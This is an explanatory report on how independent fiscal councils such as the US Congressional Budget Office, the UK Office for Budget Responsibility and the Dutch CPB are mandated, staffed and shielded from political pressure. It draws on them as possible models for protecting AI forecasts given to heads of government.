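# Independent Fiscal Councils and Official Forecasters as Models for Protecting AI Forecasts Given to Heads of Government

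## Why governments set up independent budget forecasters

An independent fiscal institution, or fiscal council, is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that forecasts, costs or assesses a government's budget. The best known are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in the United Kingdom and the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, from its Dutch name, Centraal Planbureau) in the Netherlands. Politicians use their work but are not supposed to influence the numbers. Before such bodies existed, the forecast behind a budget usually came from officials who worked for the government presenting it.

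### How a forecast makes room in a budget

A budget sets taxes and spending for future years. Nobody knows what income tax will raise in four years, because that depends on how many people will have jobs and what they will earn. So officials forecast growth, inflation, employment and wages, then use that forecast to estimate what existing taxes will raise and what existing commitments will cost. The forecast that the government uses for its budget is called the official forecast.

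Small errors in a growth forecast turn into large sums. In an illustrative economy with output of 3,000 billion, the government collects 40% of output in taxes, and its growth forecast is 0.3 percentage points too high each year for five years. Two honest forecasters could easily differ by that much. By the fifth year, forecast output is about 1.5%, or 45 billion, too high, so the plans for that year include about 18 billion of tax revenue that will not arrive. (Compounding and economic growth, left out here, would make the shortfall slightly bigger.) The four earlier years have smaller shortfalls, and all five together come to 54 billion, which the government will have to borrow unless the plans change.

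The true gap could well be wider, since tax revenue tends to move by more than output and spending on benefits moves the other way. *The fiscal rules and policy framework* (Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow, 2009) cites a UK Treasury estimate that a 1% rise in output above its sustainable level improves the budget balance by about 0.7% of national income over two years. At that ratio, the fifth-year gap would be a little over 30 billion. The Treasury made the estimate for temporary swings in output, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a lasting error about growth.

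Many governments also set themselves a fiscal rule, which limits borrowing, debt or spending. Headroom is the margin by which a forecast meets the rule. Suppose the rule in the illustrative economy is that taxes must cover day-to-day spending by year five, and that on an unbiased forecast the finance minister would miss it by 8 billion. Adding the 18 billion turns that miss into headroom of 10 billion. The minister can then announce a tax cut instead of the tax rise that was due, and still claim to be keeping the rule. The shortfall will have to be covered later, possibly by somebody else.

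Bias can also enter through the estimates for individual policies. A costing (Americans call it a score) is an estimate of what one policy would add to or take from the public finances, compared with a baseline projection that leaves the policy out. A minister stuck with an unhelpful baseline may still hope for a flattering costing, for instance one in which a tax cut pays for itself by raising growth. Costings are also harder to check afterwards than forecasts, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The Dispatch's *Republicans Take Aim at the CBO's Math* (2025) gives an example. By 2024 US federal revenue had come in about $1.5 trillion above what the CBO projected after the tax cuts of 2017. One analyst attributed most of the extra revenue to the tax cuts, while another thought the pandemic and its aftermath made any such attribution impossible.

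Ministers can produce over-optimistic forecasts without lying. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024), Robert Chote, who has a stake in the answer as the OBR's first permanent chair, writes that governments spend the proceeds of temporary booms "either cynically or because they fool themselves" that the economy has improved for good. A finance minister choosing among several defensible growth forecasts has a reason to find the highest one the most convincing, and is therefore the wrong person to choose.

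### Why governments lean towards deficits

Economists call the wider tendency of governments to borrow too much, on average, "deficit bias". *What Should Fiscal Councils Do?* (Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, 2011) is the standard account of what independent bodies can do about it. It begins with the rise in gross government debt across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, from around 40% of GDP in the mid-1970s to about 75% in the mid-1990s.

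Rising debt can be good policy. Taxes do disproportionately more harm as they get higher, so a government hit by a recession or a war does better to borrow and hold tax rates steady than to raise them sharply and cut them again later. On that theory, debt should rise after bad luck and fall after good luck. Two decades of rising debt would then require an unusual run of bad luck, and Calmfors and Wren-Lewis see no reason to believe there was one. That judgment seems a little hasty, because the period opens with the first oil crisis, after which Dutch growth fell from 5% a year to 2% (Bos and Teulings, 2012, *The world's oldest fiscal watchdog*). Some of the debt was probably due to bad luck. But the theory also includes reasons for debt to fall over time, such as keeping room to borrow in the next crisis, and debt did not fall.

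Calmfors and Wren-Lewis collect six explanations for the bias, and the explanations matter because they call for different remedies.

Poor information is the problem closest to forecasting. Politicians overrate their power to raise growth and may press civil servants for optimistic forecasts, while voters cannot easily tell whether a promised tax cut is affordable. If that is the problem, making an independent agency responsible for only the forecast would be the right fix.

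Other explanations have less to do with numbers. Ministers who may soon lose office care less about later years than voters do. A party that borrows now leaves its opponents with the debt and less room for their own plans. Each spending minister or lobby counts the whole benefit of its own project but only a small part of the cost. Governments are tempted to run a deficit to raise output briefly, whatever they promised. An outside body can still help, mostly by saying publicly when a government breaks its own rule, or by giving rival ministers a common set of figures to bargain over.

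Deficits may also persist because today's voters prefer to make people not yet born pay for them. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis concede that even perfect forecasts from a council would not change this, because everybody already knows what is going on. An independent forecaster therefore addresses one cause of deficit bias well, several others partly and this one not at all. It also cannot stop a leader from ignoring accurate numbers.

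Many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank, and the apparent success of those banks is a large part of why economists became interested in fiscal councils. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis expect that letting an independent body make budget decisions would always be more effective than having it advise. They still argue against it, because there is broad agreement on what monetary policy is for, whereas economic theory offers very little guidance on the right level of government debt. A central bank also works mostly with one instrument, while a budget contains a great many, and choices about who pays which tax, or how big the state should be, should be made by people whom voters can remove. Every fiscal council that Calmfors and Wren-Lewis surveyed was advisory. The British government accepted much the same distinction when it set up the OBR. In HM Treasury's *Government response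 to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010), ministers agreed that there were "profound differences" between setting interest rates and outsourcing a forecast.

A fiscal rule makes the advisory role workable because, once politicians have chosen the limit, the council only has to judge whether the government is on course to keep to it. The council does not have to decide how much debt is too much. But a government with a reason to break its rule has the same reason to ignore the council or close it. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis see two main defences, a reputation that deters interference and formal legal protection. They note that a reputation takes time to build, so it cannot protect a new council.

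### Where the CPB, the CBO and the OBR came from

The Dutch cabinet founded the CPB in September 1945 to help with postwar reconstruction, and protecting forecasts from political manipulation was almost a by-product. Earlier that year the economic affairs minister, Hein Vos, had asked the economist Jan Tinbergen to design a planning bureau whose economists would draft guidelines for government policy. Despite its name, the bureau never did the planning. According to the CPB's own history, the 1947 law confined it to analysis, after a debate over whether it should give advice, so that the choices stayed with politicians. From the 1946 budget onwards, the finance ministry had to base its estimates of revenue and spending on the CPB's estimates of the economy, and it lost its say over the figures for growth, unemployment, inflation and wages. Bos and Teulings, who both worked at the CPB, write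 that this limited the room for political manipulation. It also helped the ministry, because spending departments found it harder to argue with a forecast that the ministry had not written.

The CBO came out of a conflict between Congress and the president. Since 1921 the president had sent Congress an annual budget, and the executive controlled the information behind it. Alice Rivlin, the CBO's first director, recalled in Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that members of Congress relied on the executive's estimates "but were often suspicious of what they were told". After President Richard Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had voted, Congress passed the Budget Act of July 1974, which created the CBO. The office opened in February 1975. *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024) observes that presidents have an incentive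 to oversell their policies, and that before 1975 anyone who doubted the White House figures had no alternative source. The president kept a separate budget office, so the CBO's estimates compete with the executive's rather than replace them. This competition seems to have affected the White House too. Joyce reports that former career staff there said they used the prospect of a rival CBO estimate to talk political appointees out of bolder claims.

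The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the clearest case of a body created because people thought the forecasts were biased. In 1997 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), adopted a "golden rule" under which the government would borrow only to invest, on average over an economic cycle. The Treasury itself decided when the cycle began and ended. Chote and colleagues show that from 2001 almost all its forecasts for the public finances proved too optimistic. In July 2005, just as the government looked on course to break the rule, the Treasury moved the start of the cycle from 1999 back to 1997. That added £12 billion of surpluses to the calculation, according to Public Finance's *Anger as Brown redefines economic cycle* (2005), and economists and opposition politicians demanded an independent assessor.

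The suspicion of manipulation was stronger than the evidence for it. Chote and colleagues say that the Treasury could justify each change it made to the calculation and that, with hindsight, the government would have met the golden rule with or without the new start date. They attribute part of the over-optimism to tax revenue from the financial sector, which was much weaker than expected after the stock market fell between 2000 and 2002. But the episode destroyed belief in the rule. By the start of 2007, the *Financial Times* found that almost none of the independent economists it surveyed still used the rules to judge the public finances.

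The Conservatives proposed an independent forecaster in opposition in 2008, and George Osborne set one up within a week of taking office as Chancellor in May 2010. In *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*, he pointed out that the final decision on the forecast had always been the Chancellor's, and spoke of the "temptation to fiddle the figures". He complained that forecasts of the deficit three years ahead had missed by £40 billion on average over the previous decade, nearly always in the same direction. That figure comes from a political opponent, and the decade includes the financial crisis, so it cannot settle whether anyone manipulated the forecasts. Osborne's argument doesn't really depend on proof that they did. He said he was deliberately making a rod for his own back and for the backs of later chancellors, though he kept the decisions on tax and spending.

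### The spread of fiscal councils, and the question for AI

Independent fiscal councils were rare until the financial crisis of 2007–09. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists 54 at the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the crisis. In evidence for the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), Chote put the latest total at roughly 55 and said that only 18 of them prepare forecasts; most check whether the government is keeping its fiscal rules. More than 120 countries now have such rules, and almost half of those countries have a council, according to the IMF (2025). Of the 38 OECD members, 31 have one. Shinohara (2026), writing in Japanese for the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, lists the seven that do not. They include Japan, which has exceptionally high public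 debt, but also Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand, none of which has a reputation for reckless borrowing, so a country can evidently manage its finances without a council.

Fiscal councils have decades of experience giving numbers to someone who would like them to be different and who has power over the people producing them. The same problem arises when a president or prime minister reads an AI forecast, meaning an estimate or probability that an AI system produces about a future event or a policy's effect. Which features of the councils keep analysis honest when its reader is powerful, and would they do the same for an AI forecast?

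## Deciding what the forecaster does and who must use its numbers

Before a country can protect its forecaster, it has to decide what the forecaster does and whether the government must use the forecaster's numbers. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have each chosen differently, and their choices affect how easily a government can ignore the numbers and whom it blames when it must use them.

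### Who forecasts, who judges and who has to listen

The CBO works for Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties and functions*, its primary duty is to give the budget committees of both houses information about spending, revenue and the bills that would change them. It projects the budget ten years ahead, assuming current laws stay in force, and costs new proposals against that baseline. The U.S. Code's *Analysis by Congressional Budget Office* also requires a costing of nearly every bill that a committee approves, apart from the annual spending bills. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), that comes to about a thousand published costings a year. For most tax changes, the office must use figures from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation. The CBO also re-estimates the president's budget every year using its own economic forecast,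 so that Congress can compare the president's plans with rival ones on the same assumptions.

No one is required to use the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) numbers. The White House builds its budget on a forecast by its own Office of Management and Budget, while Congress usually bases its annual budget resolution on the CBO's forecast. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that neither forecast is really the official one. The CBO's costings are also only advisory. When a member objects that a bill breaks a budget rule, the U.S. Code lets the budget committees decide which estimate counts.

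The OBR has a much wider job. According to its *Briefing Paper No. 6*, the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 transferred the official forecast from the Chancellor to the OBR. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) lists what the law now requires. Twice a year the OBR must forecast the economy and the public finances for the next five years. Once a year it must judge whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules, check the accuracy of its own past forecasts, and report on whether the public finances are sustainable in the long run. It also decides whether the government's costings, which departmental analysts write, are reasonable.

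The Chancellor still writes the fiscal rules and chooses how many years the forecast covers. Ministers can tell the OBR when to produce its reports, but the law forbids them to dictate its methods. They can also change how often it assesses whether the government is meeting the rules. The OBR used to do this with every forecast, until the government cut it to once a year, a change that MPs debated in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Charter for Budget Responsibility*, 2026).

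The Dutch split the work among three bodies. Laura van Geest, who used to run the CPB and later led an external review of the OBR, explained the arrangement to the Treasury Committee. The government has had to use the CPB's economic forecast since the 1946 budget, but it makes its own projection of taxes and spending. The CPB also publishes a budget projection, which usually differs a little from the government's. For instance, when the cabinet set aside money for a rapid rise in defence spending, the CPB projected less spending and explained that it doubted the government could find the people and equipment in time.

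A third body, the Council of State (Raad van State), judges whether the budget complies with Dutch and European rules. It describes its own role as the "more normative" one and leaves forecasting to the CPB. Under a 2015 working agreement with the CPB, it can take the forecasts it needs from the CPB's publications and make requests to the CPB.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
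| Economic forecast | CBO and the White House, separately | OBR | CPB |
| Budget projection | CBO and the White House, separately | OBR | The government; the CPB publishes its own |
| Judgment on the rules | Budget committees of Congress | OBR | Council of State |
| What the government uses | The White House uses its own forecast | The OBR's forecast, for the whole budget | The CPB's forecast, for the economy only |

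Britain is unusual in having the OBR both make the official forecasts and monitor the fiscal rules. In evidence to the Treasury Committee, the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, used a 2021 OECD database to compare 35 national fiscal institutions. Only the OBR, the CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau make official forecasts, and of these only the OBR also officially monitors the fiscal rules. The IMF, counting differently, finds four countries whose budgets use a council's forecasts.

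Such counts depend on what "official" means. According to the Treasury Committee's report, the CPB makes the government's official fiscal forecast, but van Geest says the government makes its own. Her account is probably more reliable, since she ran the bureau.

Most fiscal councils have a more modest role. Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *Independent fiscal institutions*, found that the most common tasks are assessing other people's forecasts and analysing long-run sustainability. About 60% of the bodies they studied monitor fiscal rules, slightly more than half estimate what policies will cost, and slightly less than half produce an economic forecast, official or not.

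### Analysis without recommendations

The CBO will estimate what a tax cut would cost, but it won't advise Congress on whether to pass it. The OBR follows the same rule, and van Geest described the CPB's approach in similar terms, though the legal position varies.

British law is the strictest about alternative policies. The part of the 2011 Act headed *Budget responsibility* gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does its job, but the OBR must have regard to the government's policies and "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". American law, by contrast, requires the CBO to discuss alternative ways of dividing federal spending among major programmes. Every two years the office also publishes a volume of options for reducing the deficit, with an estimate for each. It doesn't choose between them. The statute's list of duties doesn't forbid it to, but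 the CBO says that policy choices involve value judgments that it "does not and should not make".

Elmendorf's reasons were democratic. He told the Treasury Committee that people were right to object that nobody had elected him. When congressional leaders of either party asked him whether they could do something, he would say that of course they could, because the decision was theirs. Van Geest was more concerned with appearances. She said a fiscal council has to look impartial as well as be impartial, and that this depends on its language. If the Dutch spending ceiling is 200 and the cabinet is heading for 202, the CPB only reports the 202. The Council of State can then call the overshoot inappropriate or say that it understands.

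Recommending policy also creates a practical problem for forecasting. A council that has recommended a policy will later have to estimate its cost and forecast an economy in which the policy either worked or didn't, so it has a stake in the answer. Even if its staff ignore that stake completely, a minister who dislikes their numbers can use it as an excuse to dismiss them.

But a strict ban can stop a forecaster from following up on an important finding. The OBR has warned for years that British debt will start rising unsustainably in the coming decades, and several MPs complained to witnesses that this warning hardly affects politics. Van Geest's review suggested that the OBR publish policy scenarios for dealing with the problem, but the OBR replied that its mandate didn't allow it. When John Grady, a Labour MP, asked whether the OBR could at least judge if the government's own plans were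 credible, Tom Josephs, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, said this would risk drawing it too far into politics.

The CPB makes the same sort of warning more useful, without recommending anything, by calculating how much the budget would have to change today for every generation to receive roughly the same benefits. This gives politicians more to act on than a forecast that debt will reach 300% of GDP in fifty years, because they can compare the figure with the savings from, say, a higher pension age. Van Geest said the method had helped the Dutch consider raising theirs. It relies on a value judgment that generations should be treated equally, but she called it the closest one could get to a neutral position, which seems fair.

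The ban on policy recommendations isn't universal either. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues identify a group of small councils, mostly with fewer than ten staff, that all make recommendations, mainly about keeping to the fiscal rules. These councils don't estimate what policies cost, and very few of them forecast, so they have fewer numbers of their own that a recommendation could make look biased. The case against making recommendations is strongest for a body whose estimates both sides have to trust.

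### An official forecast is hard to ignore and easy to blame

In 2025 the CBO estimated that a large package of tax and spending cuts would have a very small effect on economic growth, while the administration predicted a huge one. Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that at least three outside organisations produced estimates close to the CBO's, and that the administration's figure persuaded few people and damaged its credibility. Congress passed the package anyway. A British chancellor with the same package would normally have had to build the budget on the OBR's estimate, without counting revenue from growth the OBR didn't forecast.

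Josephs argued for the British model by describing the problems of councils that only comment on their government's forecast. He said their chief complaint at OECD meetings is that they cannot get information and "are not really listened to, frankly". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about information is plausible. A finance ministry has to supply the data if it needs a forecast from the OBR to complete its budget, but it can delay giving data to a council that only comments.

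The disadvantage is that the forecaster appears to be the one refusing the government money. People interviewed privately for van Geest's review considered the OBR impartial, but the press tends to write that the OBR leaves the government no room, although the government chose the rule and the OBR only measured how far the government was from it. Van Geest thought that she had been "in an easier place" at the CPB. The Dutch government publishes its own budget projection, so the CPB isn't responsible for the figure used to decide whether there is money for a tax cut.

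The OBR's second job makes this worse. By law it must judge whether the government is more likely than not to meet its targets, which reduces a wide range of possible outcomes to a pass or a fail. David Miles, another member of the OBR's committee, told MPs that headroom of plus £5 billion might mean a 51% chance of meeting the target, and headroom of minus £5 billion a 49% chance. That difference is trivial when government spending is about £1.5 trillion, but the first result lets a chancellor claim success and the second sets off a search for tax rises.

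Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, sees this as a sign that the system has failed. He writes that every six months the OBR announces either a "war chest" or a "black hole", and that much of the movement is random forecast error. Running costs are hard to cut quickly, so investment absorbs the swings, and stop-go investment is wasteful. He adds that British fiscal policy has had much worse results since 2010 than before.

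The mechanism he describes is real, but independence may not cause it. A Treasury forecast measured against the same rule with the same thin headroom would also jump about unless the Chancellor quietly smoothed it, and the OBR was created to end that temptation. The record since 2010 also includes a pandemic and an energy crisis, which makes it hard to isolate the OBR's effect. In the Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), its chair, Meg Hillier, blamed chancellors for the "razor-thin margins". Elmendorf suggested changing the rule and leaving the forecaster alone. He said a target of £100 could become £100 plus or minus 5%, or the government could keep more headroom.

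Less visibly, an official forecast can crowd out the government's own thinking. Miles worried about clever people in the Treasury spending their time trying to change the OBR's mind instead of telling the Chancellor what would be best to do, and he saw a danger that Britain had "moved a little way down that road". He would welcome a chancellor who respected the forecast, said openly that it was too pessimistic about a particular policy, and went ahead. *Fortifying the fiscal framework*, a report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, makes a similar point. Ministers are free to adopt a policy that the OBR won't count, and if it works, the benefits will appear in later forecasts. The official forecast acts as a veto mainly because governments leave themselves too little headroom to disagree with it.

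The British and Dutch duties also depend on the fact that a budget has to contain a forecast, so a law or a settled practice can determine whose forecast it is. A president deciding whether to impose sanctions, or a prime minister deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic, doesn't have to produce a document that contains a probability. An obligation to use an official AI forecast would be hard to apply in such cases, and an obligation to respond to the forecast might work better.

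### Endorsement, and comply or explain

The European Union has weaker versions of the official forecast, designed for countries whose finance ministries want to keep writing their own. Euro-area governments must use a forecast that an independent body has either produced or endorsed. Under endorsement, the ministry drafts the economic forecast and an independent council decides whether it is sound enough to base a budget on.

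Endorsement stops wild forecasts more reliably than slightly optimistic ones. Suppose a council thinks growth will be about 1.5% but would accept anything from 1.2% to 1.8% as defensible. A ministry that submits 1.8% every year will get its endorsement every year. In the illustrative economy of the previous section, a growth forecast 0.3 points too high for five years made the budget overstate revenue by 54 billion. A council could avoid this by tracking the ministry's errors and refusing forecasts that are consistently near the top of the range, but it would then have to reject a number that looks reasonable on its own.

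Under a comply-or-explain rule, the government must follow the fiscal council's assessment or say publicly why it has not. The EU revised its directive on national budget frameworks in 2024, and a memorandum to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, gives the end of 2025 as the deadline for putting it into national law. The Dutch bill to do so, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, names both the CPB and the advisory division of the Council of State (Raad van State) as the country's independent fiscal institutions. The Raad van State's *Voorjaarsrapportage 2025* (2025) already includes the cabinet's full reply alongside the Council's criticism.

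European councils find plenty to criticise. In EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), a survey of the councils, only 54% rated their government's short-term inflation forecast as plausible, down from 78% in December 2025. Conflict in the Middle East explains much of the fall, so the fall is poor evidence that governments manipulated their forecasts. The more discouraging finding is that councils keep reporting the same problems, especially over spending limits and defence, and governments have not yet taken the corrective action that the rules were supposed to trigger.

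Britain's experience suggests that a government can reply to its forecaster without explaining much. The government responds to the OBR's report on long-term sustainability, and according to Josephs it once produced a response of 100 pages. Van Geest said that the usual reply is five pages that readers find superficial. When Grady proposed a longer reply and a proper parliamentary debate, she recalled that the Dutch had created a special day for debating whether the government had done what it promised, and that it "kind of fizzled out". She thought Parliament should ask a narrow question and specify what would count as an answer. For example, it could request several options for stabilising debt, without requiring ministers to adopt any of them, and have the OBR cost each one. She warned that a government that would rather avoid the subject will never volunteer anything specific.

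### Costing promises before an election

The CPB also costs the manifestos of Dutch political parties, including opposition parties, if they volunteer. A party has to describe each policy in great detail, because the CPB can't cost a slogan and doesn't want to invent the missing parts. The analysis takes months. After the election, parties that want to form a coalition can start bargaining from figures that the same body produced by the same methods.

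Van Geest compared the exercise to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by handling it badly but hardly ever wins. But she told the Treasury Committee that it makes coalitions easier to negotiate. Most parties in the present Dutch government had submitted their manifestos, and they reached agreement more easily than the parties in the previous government, only one of which had done so. Two governments are not much evidence, and parties willing to have their plans checked may also be more willing to compromise.

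The CPB also helps the parties before they write anything. It publishes booklets called *Promising policies*, which turn ideas from political debate or economics journals into measures that a government could adopt. A party that wants more people to work can look up several possible tax changes and see roughly what each would do. The CPB tries to include something for every kind of party, because a booklet full of measures that only one side likes would amount to a recommendation. The booklets go much further than the OBR can under its ban on considering alternative policies, and van Geest said they make the CPB quite influential.

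In the most recent round of manifesto costings, the CPB replaced decimals with arrows pointing up or down, which should have discouraged people from reading too much into tiny differences. But the parties noticed that a result of 0.1 or 0.2 earned an upward arrow and anything negative earned a downward one, so they had every reason to aim just above zero. Van Geest told this story to explain her scepticism about a British proposal to judge the public finances with traffic lights. Somebody has to decide where yellow becomes green, and politicians will then aim for that point.

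The OBR also has a threshold problem, because it counts a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if that effect reaches 0.1% of GDP in five years. Miles said it would accept a coherent package of smaller policies that together reached the threshold, but that bundling five unrelated ones to do so would be "gaming the system slightly". Rounding a forecast avoids false precision, but it also gives people a reason to fight over estimates close to the threshold.

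Both former directors advised against giving the OBR the job of costing manifestos. Elmendorf noted that the CBO costs proposals by both the majority and minority parties, but works from the exact words of a bill. Campaign promises are rarely that clear, and an analyst who fills in the gaps is making political choices for the party. He also thought the work would leave the OBR even more exposed. Van Geest pointed out that Dutch parties need worked-out policies before the vote because they expect to negotiate a coalition, while British parties usually hope to govern alone. The OBR also relies heavily on the Treasury for its analysis, which would be awkward if it were checking the opposition's plans. People consulted for her review feared that the task would make the OBR look partisan.

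OBR's *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* explains that Parliament would have to change the law before the OBR could do this. MPs discussed the idea in 2014, and a Treasury review recommended against it the following year. The present arrangement favours the party in power, because its policies go into an independent forecast and the opposition's cannot. Van Geest suggested that a research body such as the Institute for Fiscal Studies could assess the opposition's policies instead. Yuan Yang, a Labour MP on the committee, remembered the institute doing such work before the last general election, but didn't think it had played a big part in the debate.

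## Protecting the director, the staff and the budget

A forecaster with a clear legal remit can still have a director who owes the job to the finance minister, or too few economists to do the work. Rules on appointment, dismissal, staffing and money are meant to prevent that. The table gives the rules for the top job at the CBO, the OBR and the CPB. It also covers Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses the federal budget for Parliament, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO doesn't forecast the economy, but a dispute over its leadership in November 2026 provides a useful contrast.

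| | Who chooses the head | Term | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore | 4 years, renewable without limit | Either chamber of Congress |
| OBR | The Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | Up to 5 years, renewable once | The Chancellor, with the Committee's consent |
| CPB | The cabinet | Recent directors stayed 6 or 7 years | The government, under civil-service rules |
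| Canada's budget officer | The cabinet, with Parliament's approval | 7 years, renewable | The cabinet, for cause |
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent | 15 years, not renewable | Congress, for listed causes |

### Who chooses the director

Under the Budget Act of 1974, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the longest-serving senator in the majority party) jointly appoint the CBO's director, after considering recommendations from both chambers' budget committees. The president of the United States has no role in the choice. The Act, as reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, requires the two leaders to choose "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness". The two committees usually take turns recommending a candidate and the leaders have accepted their choices,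 but both practices are informal.

The fitness rule has not kept out directors with a political past. Rudolph Penner, who took over in 1983, had been chief economist of the White House budget office under President Ford. Douglas Holtz-Eakin came from President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers in February 2003, when Bush's party controlled both chambers, so the joint appointment was hardly a check. Yet a month later the CBO found that Bush's budget would probably have only a small effect on growth. A former White House economist can evidently do the job honestly, at least when the White House can't remove the director.

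Phillip Swagel's current term as CBO director ends on 3 January 2027, just as Democrats take control of Congress. Swagel, a former Treasury official under Bush, has held the post since June 2019. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had not publicly named a successor. They could reappoint him or delay the decision, because the Act lets a director stay on until a successor takes over. His first term ended in January 2023, but a Republican Speaker and a Democratic president pro tempore did not agree on a second until 27 July, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023). His predecessor, Keith Hall, also stayed on for about five months while the committees deliberated, according to Roll Call's *Swagel to replace Hall as CBO director* (2019).

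Staying on works only if the director is willing. Penner left in April 1987 before Congress had chosen a successor, and two acting directors ran the office for nearly two years. The office always had someone in charge, though, because under the Act the deputy director takes over automatically. The director, not a politician, picks the deputy.

In Britain the finance minister chooses the chair of the OBR, but needs the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The Committee has the same veto over the other two members of the panel that runs the OBR. This is unusual, since most British parliamentary committees can only question a minister's candidate and give an opinion.

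A veto is much less useful if there is no time to use it. Richard Hughes resigned as chair at the end of 2025, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, did not nominate Jonathan Haskel until 23 June 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The Treasury Committee held its hearing on 15 July and complained in *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) that it had only three weeks' notice. It had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before the old chair leaves, so that the Chancellor could find another candidate if MPs refused the first. Hughes left too suddenly for anyone to meet that target, but the Treasury still took about half a year to nominate his successor.

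Reeves wanted the new chair in place for the Budget. If the Committee had refused Haskel, the OBR might well have had no permanent chair for it. The Committee consented the day after the hearing, but warned that a future committee could ignore any Treasury request for speed. Haskel had spent six years on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates and looked well qualified, so the delay probably did little harm. With a weaker candidate, MPs would have had to choose between approving a poor chair and leaving the post vacant.

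### When the president nominates the watchdog

Like the CBO, the GAO works for Congress, but the president nominates its head, the comptroller general. The office has about 3,000 staff, and the comptroller general can sue the executive for withholding money that Congress has approved, a power the CBO lacks. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) notes that a recent Supreme Court ruling suggested nobody else may have standing to do so. A president who wants to withhold money therefore has a strong interest in who gets the job.

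In 1980 Congress tried to narrow the president's choice of GAO head. It passed a law requiring a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates whenever the job falls vacant. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how slow the process is. After a vacancy in 1996, the commission interviewed candidates for months and failed to agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list. Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after the previous head had left. The next search also took about two years and ended in separate lists.

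In 2026 Republican leaders skipped the commission. The last comptroller general had completed a 15-year term at the end of 2025, leaving the GAO under an acting head. On the afternoon of 11 November, Republican staff on the Senate committee that handles the nomination asked some Democratic offices for names by eight the next morning. Five days later President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) notes that the GAO had repeatedly found that the administration was withholding money illegally.

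Rand Paul, who chairs the committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that the parties had submitted separate lists last time too. The last search did end that way, but Paul left out that the commission had first interviewed about 20 candidates. That search took more than a year, compared with the 24 hours offered this time (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*).

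Like Ueland, Penner and Holtz-Eakin had worked for presidents, but Congress chose them for their posts. Ueland's case is different because he would owe the job to the president, whom the GAO may have to sue.

By 1 December the committee had sent the nomination to the full Senate (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up*, 2026). Ueland had persuaded one Republican critic, John Curtis, by promising to uphold the GAO's independence, as Talking Points Memo reported with some scepticism in *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). Another, Thom Tillis, refused to let party leaders include Ueland in a single vote with other nominees. On 2 December Tillis said he would keep blocking the nomination because he objected to the process, not to Ueland (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). The 1980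 law did not require the president to wait for the commission's names, and the main remaining obstacle was Tillis, over whom his party has little leverage because he is retiring.

### How long the director serves and who can dismiss

A new Congress would find it very hard to undo a late appointment at the GAO. The comptroller general serves a 15-year term, which protects a bad choice as much as a good one. Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution on one of several listed grounds, and the president can veto a joint resolution.

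The CBO's rules are much looser. The leaders of both chambers appoint the director, but either chamber can dismiss the director by resolution, and the Act doesn't require a reason. Formally, this is weak protection, although neither chamber has ever used the power. One advantage is that an outgoing majority gains little by rushing to appoint an ally, because the next House or Senate could remove that person within days.

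British law protects a sitting OBR chair better, because the Chancellor also needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss one. In September 2022 an incoming chancellor sacked the Treasury's top official within days of taking office, but could not have sacked the OBR chair without the committee's consent.

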